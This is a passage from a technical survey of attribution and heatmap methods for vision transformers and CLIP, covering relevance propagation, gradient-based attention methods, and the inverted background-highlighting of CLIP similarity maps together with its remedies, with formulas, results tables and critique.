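GradSkip replaces most of the rules with estimates based on gradients. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, start by scoring the last layer's patch tokens by the size of their activations and gradients. They then move the relevance back one layer at a time:

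$$R^{\ell-1}=\beta_\ell\,\tilde W_\ell^{\top}R^{\ell}+(1-\beta_\ell)\,R^{\ell}$$

The first term redistributes relevance between patches through a weighted attention map $\tilde W_\ell$. A head gets more weight in this map if it attends to tokens with large gradients and if it concentrates its attention on few patches. The second term leaves relevance where it is, as the skip connection does. A final rescaling keeps the total relevance constant.

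The split $\beta_\ell$ compares the layer's output $O^\ell$ with its input $O^{\ell-1}$, both multiplied by the same gradient:

$$\beta_\ell=\frac{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^\ell|}{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^\ell|+\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^{\ell-1}|}$$

Buratti and colleagues want a block that barely changes its input to pass nearly all relevance along the skip connection. The formula does this only if $O^\ell$ excludes what the skip connection carried. If $O^\ell$ is the block's full output, a block that changes nothing has $O^\ell=O^{\ell-1}$ and $\beta_\ell=0.5$, the fixed value that rollout assumes. In a standard ViT-B/16, the calculation also has to start before the final patch tokens, because they have no gradient.

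The reported results are strong. The table gives results for ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and the mean colour replaces missing pixels. GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations per heatmap, and MUTEX tests masks built from attention maps.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
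| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| AttnLRP with position | 0.32 | 0.614 | 68 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |

GradSkip also led on SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel, with an mIoU of 0.371 versus 0.163 for AttnLRP. On DeiT-Base, MUTEX was slightly ahead in the pointing game, at 0.837 to 0.831.

Some of GradSkip's lead may come from tuning. Buratti and colleagues chose its two settings on ImageNet validation images with the same model and faithfulness measure, though they tuned the competing methods as well. Turning off the threshold that filters out weak heads lowers GradSkip's score from 0.45 to 0.37, below MUTEX but still above AttnLRP. AttnLRP's fine detail may also lower its pointing game score, since a single noisy pixel can be the highest point of the heatmap.

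AttnLRP's ranking here is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where it scored more than twice as high as gradient-weighted rollout. The two studies used different measures and different versions of the competing method, so neither shows which method is more faithful. A later section compares AttnLRP with a wider range of methods.

### A rule for every operation

Gradients are available for almost any network because programming libraries compute them automatically, but LRP needs its own rule for every operation between the target score and the image. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) lists vision transformers and a handful of language-model families as the models that AttnLRP's software supported. Each model required a modified copy of its code.

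DynamicLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) using rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of rules for whole layers. It follows the record of operations that the deep learning library keeps for computing gradients. This record lacks some of the values that LRP needs. For $c=a+b$, both gradients are 1, so the library doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two inputs. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues backward until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes it.

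Across 15 models, DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 recorded operations, including all 779 in ViT-B/16 and all 2,178 in a SigLIP 2 model. In a perturbation test on 1,000 images with ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients, a common gradient method. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 images per second versus 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB versus 0.96 GB).

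The equal scores are unsurprising, because Lee and Millan Arias set up their rules to imitate AttnLRP and skipped the softmax. The scores show that the general software works on this model, but they are little evidence that its rules are the right ones. Lee and Millan Arias also set γ in the γ-rule to 130 for the patch-embedding layer and 0.001 for the linear layers, which is very different from what Achtibat and colleagues chose. Anyone who reports an LRP heatmap therefore needs to state the γ values along with the rules.

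According to *HiLRP* (2026), existing LRP methods for transformers conserve relevance only when every token can attend to every other and the token grid keeps its size. On other designs, they either stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning, for example when a normalization layer drives it to zero. The second failure is more dangerous because heatmaps are usually rescaled, which hides how little of the score is left. *HiLRP* proposes building propagation rules from a few basic parts of attention, including one that rearranges tokens and passes relevance through exactly.

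## Gradients of attention maps

A simpler family of methods than relevance propagation computes only how much the target score would change if an attention weight rose slightly. In the last block of ViT-B/16, this gradient is again $g\cdot v_j$, which measures how strongly patch $j$'s value vector supports the class. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives roughly the patch's contribution to the class score.

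Multiplying attention by its gradient keeps both of the factors that the two common versions of Grad-CAM separate. In the earlier example with two patches, patch 1 had an attention weight of 0.8 and a support of 1, and patch 2 had 0.2 and 3. The products are 0.8 and 0.6, which are the patches' actual contributions. The gradient alone gives 1 and 3, because it measures the effect of adding attention without accounting for how much each patch received.

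### Attention times gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified their relevance method from the year before by putting plain attention weights in place of the relevance scores. For each layer, they multiply the attention weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

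$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A\odot A\big)^{+}$$

A table $R$ keeps track of how much each token depends on every input token. It starts as the identity matrix, because no token has yet drawn on another, and each self-attention layer updates it:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of the final $R$, excluding the class token's own entry. $R$ is the product $(I+\bar A_{12})\cdots(I+\bar A_1)$. This is attention rollout with gradient-weighted attention maps and without the factor of 1/2 at each layer. The gradients make the heatmap class-specific.

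The heatmap depends on the scale of the target score. If the entries of $\bar A$ are small, $R$ is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' maps, but if they are large, products of several layers' maps dominate. Multiplying an image-text similarity by 100 can therefore change its heatmap, so a description of the method should state the scale.

On ViT-Base, leaving out relevance propagation changed little. For the predicted class, the negative perturbation score improved from 54.16 to 54.61, and the positive score worsened slightly from 17.03 to 17.32. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the relevance step is unnecessary, especially since it requires a custom version of every layer. Their result applies only to the relevance rules they had been using. AttnLRP's newer rules later did much better than this method in a perturbation test.

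### Attention between two inputs

In some image-text models, words attend to patches and patches attend to words. Let $s$ be the tokens that supply the queries and $q$ the tokens that supply the keys and values. The table $R^{sq}$ records how much each $s$ token depends on the $q$ tokens, and it starts at zero because the two inputs have not yet met. When the $s$ tokens attend to the $q$ tokens, the updates are

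$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{qq},\qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{qs}$$

Here $\bar R^{ss}$ and $\bar R^{qq}$ are rescaled versions of the self-attention tables. The rescaling subtracts the identity, scales each remaining row to sum to one, and adds the identity back, so that the contributions a token received from other tokens count as much as its own initial contribution. Later self-attention among the $s$ tokens also spreads the contributions they received from the other input, through the update $R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar A R^{sq}$.

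For example, an object detector's query token attends only to patch 1, with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.4. Patch 1 had already taken in some content from patch 2, so its rescaled row is 1.25 for itself and 0.75 for patch 2. If the query has not mixed with other queries, patch 1 gets 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 and patch 2 gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Patch 2 therefore receives heat although the query never attended to it.

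Chefer and colleagues tested the rules on LXMERT, which answers questions about images, and on the detector DETR. For LXMERT, they removed image regions and measured accuracy on 10,000 questions. For DETR, they turned the heatmap of each detected object into a mask and compared it with the true outline.

| Method | LXMERT: negative perturbation | LXMERT: positive perturbation | DETR: average precision |
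|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 63.24 | 51.10 | 13.1 |
| Relevance method of 2020, adapted | 61.46 | 52.75 | 7.2 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 60.08 | 59.21 | 2.3 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 0.1 |

The differences on LXMERT are small partly because the model can often predict the answer from the question, which it still receives. The lead on DETR is much larger, and without accumulation over layers the score drops from 13.1 to 0.1. But the masks are rough. The evaluation counted a mask as correct from an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, and it left out small objects. At a stricter setting, the older methods did only slightly better than chance, while the new one did two to three times better.

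### LeGrad: the gradient as the heatmap

LeGrad, the method Bousselham and colleagues developed, drops the attention weight and uses the gradient itself. It also asks each layer for its own prediction. At layer $\ell$, it averages all 197 tokens and multiplies the mean by $w_c$, which holds either the classifier's weights for the class or the vector of a text:

$$s^\ell=w_c\cdot\frac{1}{197}\sum_i z_{\ell,i}$$

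The score of patch $j$ at this layer is the average positive gradient over the 12 heads and all the tokens $i$ that could attend to the patch. The heatmap is the mean over the $L$ layers:

$$E^\ell_j=\frac{1}{12\cdot197}\sum_h\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A^\ell_{h,ij}}\Big)^{+},\qquad E_j=\frac1L\sum_\ell E^\ell_j$$

Because $s^\ell$ is computed directly from layer $\ell$, its gradient does not pass through later layers. Adding the layers instead of multiplying them also makes the rescaled heatmap independent of the scale of the target score. A drawback is that LeGrad explains scores the model does not compute. In ViT-B/16, the classifier receives only the final class token and is not trained on an average of tokens from layer 3.

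LeGrad, applied to an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, located objects much better than competing methods on OpenImagesV7, which has 36,702 images labelled with points instead of full outlines. One of those methods, TextSpan, compares a model's internal features with the text without using gradients, and a later section explains it.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation: mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation: mean average precision | OpenImagesV7: mIoU on points |
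|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 82.49 | 48.38 |
| Attention times gradient | 47.47 | 78.29 | 5.87 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 44.50 | 70.30 | 8.72 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 76.05 | 0.94 |
| TextSpan | 40.26 | 81.40 | 9.44 |

The mIoU figures exaggerate LeGrad's advantage. LeGrad leads TextSpan by 18 points in mIoU but by only one in mean average precision, which needs no threshold. Bousselham and colleagues binarized the heatmaps at 0.5 in both tests. If one patch is far hotter than the rest, almost no others exceed 0.5 once the map is rescaled to the range 0 to 1, even if the map ranks them well. LeGrad's large lead on OpenImagesV7 is therefore probably due in part to its more evenly spread values.

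LeGrad and TextSpan score almost the same on perturbation tests, which depend only on the ranking. These scores are for the true class on four OpenCLIP models, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Negative: LeGrad | Negative: TextSpan | Negative: attention times gradient | Positive: LeGrad | Positive: TextSpan | Positive: attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 52.27 | 52.81 | 49.28 | 13.97 | 14.26 | 17.70 |
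| ViT-L/14 | 54.48 | 54.42 | 50.37 | 15.23 | 16.12 | 20.14 |
| ViT-H/14 | 61.72 | 61.91 | 56.56 | 18.26 | 19.14 | 26.16 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 64.67 | 64.95 | 58.27 | 20.28 | 21.06 | 28.45 |

LeGrad is much faster than TextSpan, at 96 images per second on ViT-B/16 versus 3.8. Attention times gradient manages 21 and Grad-CAM 108.

Larger models need more layers in the average. In the negative perturbation test, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as layers were added. On ViT-L/14, using all layers instead of only the last raised the score from 49.32 to 54.48. Bousselham and colleagues infer that large models gather information into the class token over more layers. Localization improved for every model as layers were added, up to a plateau.

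The method also works on SigLIP, where it applies attention pooling to each layer's tokens and takes the gradient of the pooling weights. It scored 25.40 on OpenImagesV7, compared with 6.97 for Grad-CAM and 1.94 for attention times gradient. With ImageBind, a model that matches images with sounds, it raised the mean average precision for locating a sound's source from 18.3 to 48.0.

### Whether a pure gradient removes attention's artefacts

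Suppose a patch of sky with a high-norm token has an attention weight of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.1, while an object patch has an attention weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 1. Multiplying attention by gradient gives the sky 0.03 and the object 0.01, so the sky scores three times as high as the object. With the gradient alone, the object scores ten times as high as the sky. Bousselham and colleagues argue that this is why LeGrad's maps are cleaner, because activations that stay the same across prompts should have only small gradients.

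The argument holds only if the sky token gives the class little support, which is not guaranteed. High-norm tokens carry information about the whole image, so their values may support the class strongly. In that case, the gradient highlights the sky too.

The perturbation results are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. LeGrad's lead over attention times gradient grows with model size, from 3.0 to 6.4 points in the negative test, and high-norm tokens are mostly a problem in large models. But the two methods also differ in how they combine layers and which score they explain, and these differences could account for the lead.

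With SigLIP, Bousselham and colleagues found that every method they tested, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. Since the gradient alone did not filter out these regions, they made a second heatmap for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set to zero every location in the original heatmap that scored above 0.8 in the second.

*DEX-AR* extends the approach to models that generate text, with mixed results. In the multimodal assistant LLaVA-1.5, its gradient-only maps put 27.75% of their heat on the object, compared with 26.60% for attention times gradient. In PaliGemma, the gradient-only maps did worse, with 20.43% versus 23.52%. DEX-AR also filters the attention heads, so the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 may not come from dropping the attention weights.

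Clean maps may also be less specific to a class. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compared LeGrad with the 2020 relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. On ViT-B/16, LeGrad scored 80.1% in the energy-based pointing game and the relevance method 80.8%. In the grid pointing game, which usually tiles photographs of different classes into one picture, LeGrad scored 47.7% and the relevance method 55.0%. With DINO, the grid scores were 29.0% and 50.0%. LeGrad thus finds objects well but is worse than the relevance method at picking out the one of the right class, perhaps because its maps from lower layers respond to objects of any class.

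Attention Guided CAM, or AGCAM, keeps the attention factor but flattens it. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, blame the softmax for the hot spots, because it exaggerates differences between match scores. Match scores of 6, 2 and 2 become weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. AGCAM applies a sigmoid to each score instead, which gives 0.998, 0.88 and 0.88. It multiplies these values by the positive gradients and adds up all heads and layers:

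$$L^c=\sum_\ell\sum_h \mathrm{sigmoid}(e^{\ell,h})\odot\big(\nabla A^{\ell,h}\big)^{+}$$

where $e^{\ell,h}$ holds the class token's match scores. With a factor this flat, the result is often close to a pure gradient. The sigmoid values also play no part in the prediction, so they do not describe how the model distributed its attention.

### Putting gradients into rollout

Another group of methods keeps rollout's multiplication of layers but adds gradient information. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) weights each head by the total size of its gradients before the rollout. On a ViT-Large trained further on small images, deletion improved from 12.17 to 10.64 and insertion from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM scored better on deletion, at 10.09. GMAR uses only the size of the gradients, so a head that counts against the class gets as much weight as one that supports it equally strongly.

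Decision-aware attention propagation, or DAP, acts on patches instead of heads. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, first compute a Grad-CAM heatmap and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This gives each patch a prior $d_j$, and the class token gets a prior of 1. In every layer, DAP multiplies each entry of the attention map, with the identity added for the skip connection, by the priors of both tokens. It then makes each row add up to one:

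$$T_{ij}=\frac{(\bar A+I)_{ij}\,d_i d_j}{\sum_k(\bar A+I)_{ik}\,d_i d_k}=\frac{(\bar A+I)_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k(\bar A+I)_{ik}\,d_k}$$

The receiving token's prior $d_i$ cancels, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, so only the prior of the token that supplies the information matters. The patch that Grad-CAM scored lowest has a prior of 0, so it ends with no heat whatever the attention maps contain.

The evaluation of DAP used 800 ImageNet images. "Top patches" is the share of the class probability that remains when only the highest-scored 10% of patches are visible. Class sensitivity is 0 if the patch rankings for the predicted class and its closest rival are identical. Attribution rollout, an older method, weights the attention heads by integrated gradients.

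| Method | ViT-B: deletion | ViT-B: top patches | ViT-B: class sensitivity | ViT-L: deletion | ViT-L: top patches | ViT-L: class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.633 | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.733 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.570 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.648 | 0.146 | 0.343 | 0.773 | 0.132 |
| AGCAM | 0.235 | 0.673 | 0.110 | 0.379 | 0.703 | 0.126 |
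| Attribution rollout | 0.269 | 0.533 | 0.046 | 0.436 | 0.501 | 0.056 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.565 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.564 | 0.322 | 0.000 |

DAP is far better than plain rollout, but most of the improvement comes from the Grad-CAM map it uses as a prior. Applying this prior once, after an ordinary rollout, gave almost the same scores as DAP on ViT-B (0.629 for top patches and 0.252 for class sensitivity). On the smallest model, ViT-T, DAP's deletion score was worse than plain rollout's, at 0.200 versus 0.187. LeGrad beat DAP on both models in deletion and top patches, but its heatmaps changed much less between classes, which is consistent with the grid pointing game results. GMAR's earlier gains over rollout did not appear on these models.

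### When the softmax is saturated

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a patch. The difference is greatest when one patch gets nearly all the attention. If $e_j$ is the match score of patch $j$ before the softmax, the gradient of the class score is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial e_j}=a_{0j}\;g\cdot(v_j-o_0)$$

Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and only the first supports the class, with $g\cdot v_1=2$. The head's output then contributes 1.96, and the gradient with respect to patch 1's match score is 0.98 × (2 − 1.96), or about 0.04. Blocking attention to that patch would lower the score for the class by 1.96. The gradient is tiny because a small change in the match score would hardly change a weight already close to one.

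Taking the gradient after the softmax, as Chefer's method and LeGrad do, avoids this within the layer itself. Multiplying attention by this gradient gives patch 1 the correct score of 1.96. But for an early layer, Chefer's method still depends on gradients passing back through later layers, and the part that passes through their queries and keys nearly vanishes wherever attention is saturated. LeGrad avoids that path but can overrate a patch that receives little attention. If patch 2 had a support of 5, LeGrad would score it 5 and patch 1 only 2, although their contributions are 0.05 and 1.96.

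GradToken is more vulnerable to saturation because it uses gradients from before the softmax. Cheng and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's query in the last block and compare it with each patch's key. They then spread the scores between patches using the average attention of the lower layers. A saturated head has a small query gradient, so it adds little to the heatmap even if the prediction depends on it. GradToken still localizes well, with an mIoU of 68.24 on ImageNet-Segmentation versus 63.70 for AGCAM, both at their best thresholds. Its negative perturbation score on ViT-B/16 was 58.37 for the predicted class. These high scores suggest that saturation does not ruin the average heatmap, but they don't rule out errors on individual images.

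Integrated gradients address the problem by averaging the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the actual input. Cheng and colleagues describe versions for attention heads, including attribution rollout. In the DAP tests, attribution rollout had the best deletion score on ViT-T, at 0.112, but fell behind LeGrad and AGCAM on the larger models. It also must repeat the gradient calculation at every step.

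## Why CLIP heatmaps highlight the background

CLIP's text and image vectors share one space, so a heatmap can be made by comparing a text with each image patch directly, without gradients or attention maps. These heatmaps are often hottest on the background and coldest on the object that the text names, and Grad-CAM tends to fail in the same way on CLIP's vision transformers. A hot background could mean that the method misrepresents how the model works, or that the model relies on the background.

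### How CLIP scores an image against a text

In CLIP's vision transformers, the image encoder normalizes the final class token and projects it to an image vector $u$. The text encoder, also a transformer, does the same with the token that marks the end of the text, which gives a text vector $t$. The score is their cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' directions but not on their lengths:

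$$s=\cos(u,t)=\frac{u\cdot t}{\|u\|\,\|t\|}$$

To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for every class and picks the class with the highest score.

Training makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones. For a batch of $N$ images and their texts, Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

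The first term rewards image $i$ for matching its own text better than the other texts, and the second rewards text $i$ for matching its own image better than the other images. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count.

A similarity map applies the same comparison to each patch. The program normalizes and projects each final patch token as it does the class token, producing a vector $p_j$, and computes $m_j=\cos(p_j,t)$. It then arranges these values in a grid, enlarges the grid and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

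The cells of a class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The values $m_j$ in this map do not add up to CLIP's score $s$ in this way, because CLIP computes $s$ without using the final patch tokens. Every $m_j$ could therefore change while $s$ stayed the same.

### Hot backgrounds and cold objects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) first reported the inverted maps in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They measured the effect as a score contrast, the mean of the rescaled map on the object minus its mean elsewhere, in percent. The contrast is negative when the background is hotter. Their follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), tested two ResNets and three vision transformers on four image collections. The contrast was negative in all 20 cases, ranging from −9.90 to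 −27.88. The maps also had small hot spots scattered over places unrelated to the text.

The table gives their 2023 results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on two of the collections, Pascal VOC and COCO. The last three rows cover remedies explained below.

| Method | VOC: mIoU | VOC: contrast | COCO: mIoU | COCO: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | 17.36 | −19.86 | 9.74 | −23.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.90 | −14.51 | 9.89 | −18.91 |
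| Attention times gradient | 30.64 | 6.76 | 18.33 | 7.99 |
| Reversed similarity map | 37.36 | 18.51 | 26.12 | 22.41 |
| ECLIP | 48.46 | 28.83 | 24.67 | 18.95 |
| CLIP Surgery | 55.78 | 41.64 | 35.23 | 35.43 |

Grad-CAM's maps are clearly inverted on this model. On CLIP's ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's contrast was between 0.76 and 1.89, so it barely separated the object from the background in either direction.

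The mIoU of the plain similarity map is probably close to the lowest possible. The 2022 tests used the best threshold for each image. When a map is inverted, that threshold marks nearly the whole image, so the IoU is about equal to the object's share of the image. This would explain why five very different networks all scored between 17.3 and 18.0 on VOC.

Lee and Choi found the same inversion. When they ranked the 576 patches of CLIP's ViT-L/14 by similarity to a phrase describing one object, the patches on that object clustered near the bottom. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing individual words with patches.

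### The pooling step

In 2022, Li and colleagues first checked whether CLIP's image features were poor. When they initialized the image encoder with DINO's weights instead, the attention maps followed objects much better, but the similarity maps remained inverted.

Next they froze CLIP and trained new projections with three ways of combining the patch tokens into one image vector. The contrast was −13.86 with attention pooling, −4.11 with averaging and 16.67 with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each channel. They concluded that averaging moves features between regions. To show this, they found the patch in each of 512 channels whose value was closest to the pooled value. When the object filled between a quarter and three quarters of the image, that patch was on the object under one kind of pooling and on the background under the other in about 248 channels.

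The pooling experiment is more convincing than this explanation of it. An average over many patches need not resemble the patch that contributed most, so the closest match may be almost arbitrary. If the two marked patches were unrelated and the object filled half the picture, about half of the channels would switch between object and background, which is close to the reported 248 of 512. Averaging also does not usually ruin class activation maps in ordinary classifiers, and Li and colleagues do not explain why CLIP is more sensitive to it.

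### Attention between unlike patches

Li and colleagues' 2023 paper attributes the problem to attention. A patch's query and the other patches' keys come from different learned matrices, so a patch on a cat may match the wall better than the rest of the cat. Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring patch on the similarity map and found that usually little of its last-layer attention fell on the object. However, the test is partly circular, because the highest-scoring patch on an inverted map tends to lie on the background.

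They proposed comparing the patches' values with each other instead:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt d)\,V\quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{softmax}(VV^{\top}/\sqrt d)\,V$$

A vector usually matches itself and similar vectors best, so each patch now draws mainly on patches that look like it. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this change more cleanly in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*. They changed only the last layer and labelled each patch with its best-matching class name. On VOC, mIoU rose from 13.35 to 45.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 6.48 to 24.55 for ViT-L/14. Keeping the original queries and keys but setting the smallest attention weights to zero raised the ViT-B/16 score to 23.25.

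But matching queries with queries or keys with keys is not enough by itself. On ViT-L/14, it gave slightly lower scores than the original attention. In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point to the last layer's skip connection instead. They used different parts of that layer in CLIP's ViT-B/16 to segment images from COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and surroundings. The sum of the skip connection and the attention output reached an mIoU of 4.4, and the skip connection alone reached 0.01. The attention output alone reached 11.6, even though it still compared queries with keys. The researchers argue that the new attention schemes work partly because they make the attention output larger relative to the skip connection.

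*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the inversion through the last block of ViT-B/16 on COCO. At each stage, it checked whether the patch most similar to an object's name lay inside the object's bounding box. The gap is the mean similarity inside the box minus the mean outside.

| Stage of the last block | Hottest patch in box | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Block input | 15.7% | −0.013 |
| Attention output | 48.9% | 0.091 |
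| Attention output plus skip connection | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Block output | 19.9% | −0.042 |

The original attention step therefore produces a map that correctly highlights the object over the background, but the skip connection inverts it again by adding back the old patch tokens. The MLP makes the map only slightly worse. Query-key attention in earlier layers may still cause the inversion, since the last block receives those layers' output, but within the last block the skip connection does more harm than query-key attention.

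### Features that every text shares

Li and colleagues propose another cause for the scattered hot spots. They computed a similarity map for an empty text and found that it closely resembled the maps for real class names, so much of each map comes from features unrelated to the text.

Lan and colleagues found a likely source in the image encoder, where a few channels dominate the tokens that the skip connection carries. Peak values in the last layer are nearly 90 times as high as in early layers. Vectors with the same few dominant channels point in similar directions, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes them. The text encoder may contribute too. Lee and Choi found that 68% of the end-of-text token's final-layer attention went to the start-of-text token, and only 14% to the words describing the object.

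Shared features also explain how a model with inverted heatmaps can still classify many patches correctly. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning*, classified single VOC patches by their similarity to class names, and ViT-B/16 got 52.49% right. To classify a patch correctly, the model only has to match it to the right class name better than to the other names, but a heatmap compares how well different patches match one name. If the wall matches every text well, a cat patch can match "cat" better than "sofa" and still match "cat" less well than the wall does.

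### What training leaves unconstrained

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the poor match between patches and texts to CLIP's loss, which compares only whole images with whole texts. The loss trains patch tokens to supply useful information to the class token, but it doesn't train them to align with the right text.

Their experiments support this. Patch accuracy was 27.91% for ViT-L/14, although that model classifies whole images better than ViT-B/16. They then trained a new projection of the patches, weighting each patch by its similarity to the caption before pooling, and accuracy rose to 95.33% for ViT-L/14 and 96.51% for ViT-B/16. CLIP's patch tokens also indicated more accurately than DINO's whether two patches belonged to the same class. The tokens therefore contained information about class, but not in a form that matched the text vectors.

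A missing constraint explains why the maps are unreliable, but alone it should produce a contrast near zero, not a consistently negative one. Lee and Choi's data suggest why the contrast is negative. The object's patches also ranked low in similarity to the image's own class token, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that background tokens often resemble the class token more. Training pulls the class token toward the text, so tokens that resemble the class token should also match the text. High-norm tokens, which appear on plain background and store information about the whole image, would have the same effect. This explanation combines separate findings, and it fits them better than the idea that CLIP prefers backgrounds.

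### Reversing the map or learning a new match

The simplest remedy replaces each rescaled value $m_j$ with $1-m_j$. It needs no training, and in the table it beats both Grad-CAM and attention times gradient. It also works when keeping only some of an image's patches to save computation. Lee and Choi kept the patches least similar to the text, plus some that supply context. With two thirds of the patches removed, a model that outlines described objects retained about 90% of its performance. When *AnchorPrune* (2026) kept 32 patches for the assistant LLaVA-1.5, choosing them by reversed similarity gave higher scores on all three of its benchmarks.

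These results confirm that the inversion is systematic, but the reversed map is still not an explanation, because low similarity at a patch is not a reason for a high score. Reversal also introduces errors on images where the original map was correct.

ECLIP, the method from the 2022 paper, learns a new match between patches and texts in four steps:

1. Run the frozen image encoder and take its patch tokens.
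2. Multiply each token by the attention that DINO's last layer gives that patch, which favours objects.
3. Keep the highest value in each channel across all patches, which gives one image vector.
4. Train new image and text projections with CLIP's loss on three million captioned images.

At test time, the program uses the new projections to draw an ordinary similarity map without the DINO mask. CLIP's predictions stay the same because its weights do not change. But the heatmap now shows a match that CLIP never computes, and it reflects what the projections learned from DINO about where objects usually are. On COCO, this heatmap does worse than reversing CLIP's original map.

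### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery (2023) needs no training. It keeps the original network running and adds a second path, starting at block 7 by default. At each block from there on, it applies value-to-value attention to the original path's tokens and adds the result to the second path. The second path skips the MLPs because their outputs were often far from the embedding of the matching text. Its final tokens are used to compute the similarity map, while the original path still produces the score.

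The separate path matters because later layers do not work properly when their inputs are altered. On the Pascal Context dataset, changing the attention in several layers of the original path gave a contrast of −7.73. Using a separate path gave 32.30, and leaving out the MLPs raised this to 34.32.

CLIP Surgery then removes what the texts share. It multiplies the patch and text vectors channel by channel, averages the products over all classes, and subtracts the average before adding up the channels. Because addition is linear, the result is the same as subtracting an average similarity:

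$$S_{jc}=\cos(p_j,t_c)-\frac1C\sum_{c'=1}^{C}w_{c'}\cos(p_j,t_{c'})$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and the weight $w_{c'}$ is larger for classes that match the whole image well. The weights stay close to one in practice, since a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes them by a factor of only about 1.22. With both weights set to one, an example with two patches and two classes looks like this:

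| Patch | "cat" | "sofa" | Average | "cat" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Wall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the heatmap for the text "cat", the wall scores higher than the cat before the subtraction and lower afterwards. The best class for each patch does not change, because CLIP Surgery subtracts the same amount from every class at that patch. But the heatmap depends on which other classes are on the list. With only one text, CLIP Surgery subtracts the map for an empty text instead.

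Most of the improvement comes from the second path, which raised the contrast on Pascal Context from −16.73 to 31.15 and mIoU from 15.76 to 43.47. Subtraction added about three points to each.

Subtraction also helps CLIP find all the labels for an image with several objects. On NUS-Wide, a dataset of photographs with several labels each, applying it to the class token's scores raised mean average precision from 35.58 to 47.19 for ViT-B/16 and from 32.75 to 39.99 for ResNet-50. Mean average precision is based on ranking all images for each label, so an image that matches every text well can rank too high unless the shared part is removed. The gain shows that shared features affect the class token's scores as well as the patch maps.

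### A better map of a different computation

CLIP does not compute its score from the tokens that CLIP Surgery displays. CLIP Surgery's good localization therefore shows that the frozen weights contain information about where the object is, but not that the score depended on that information.

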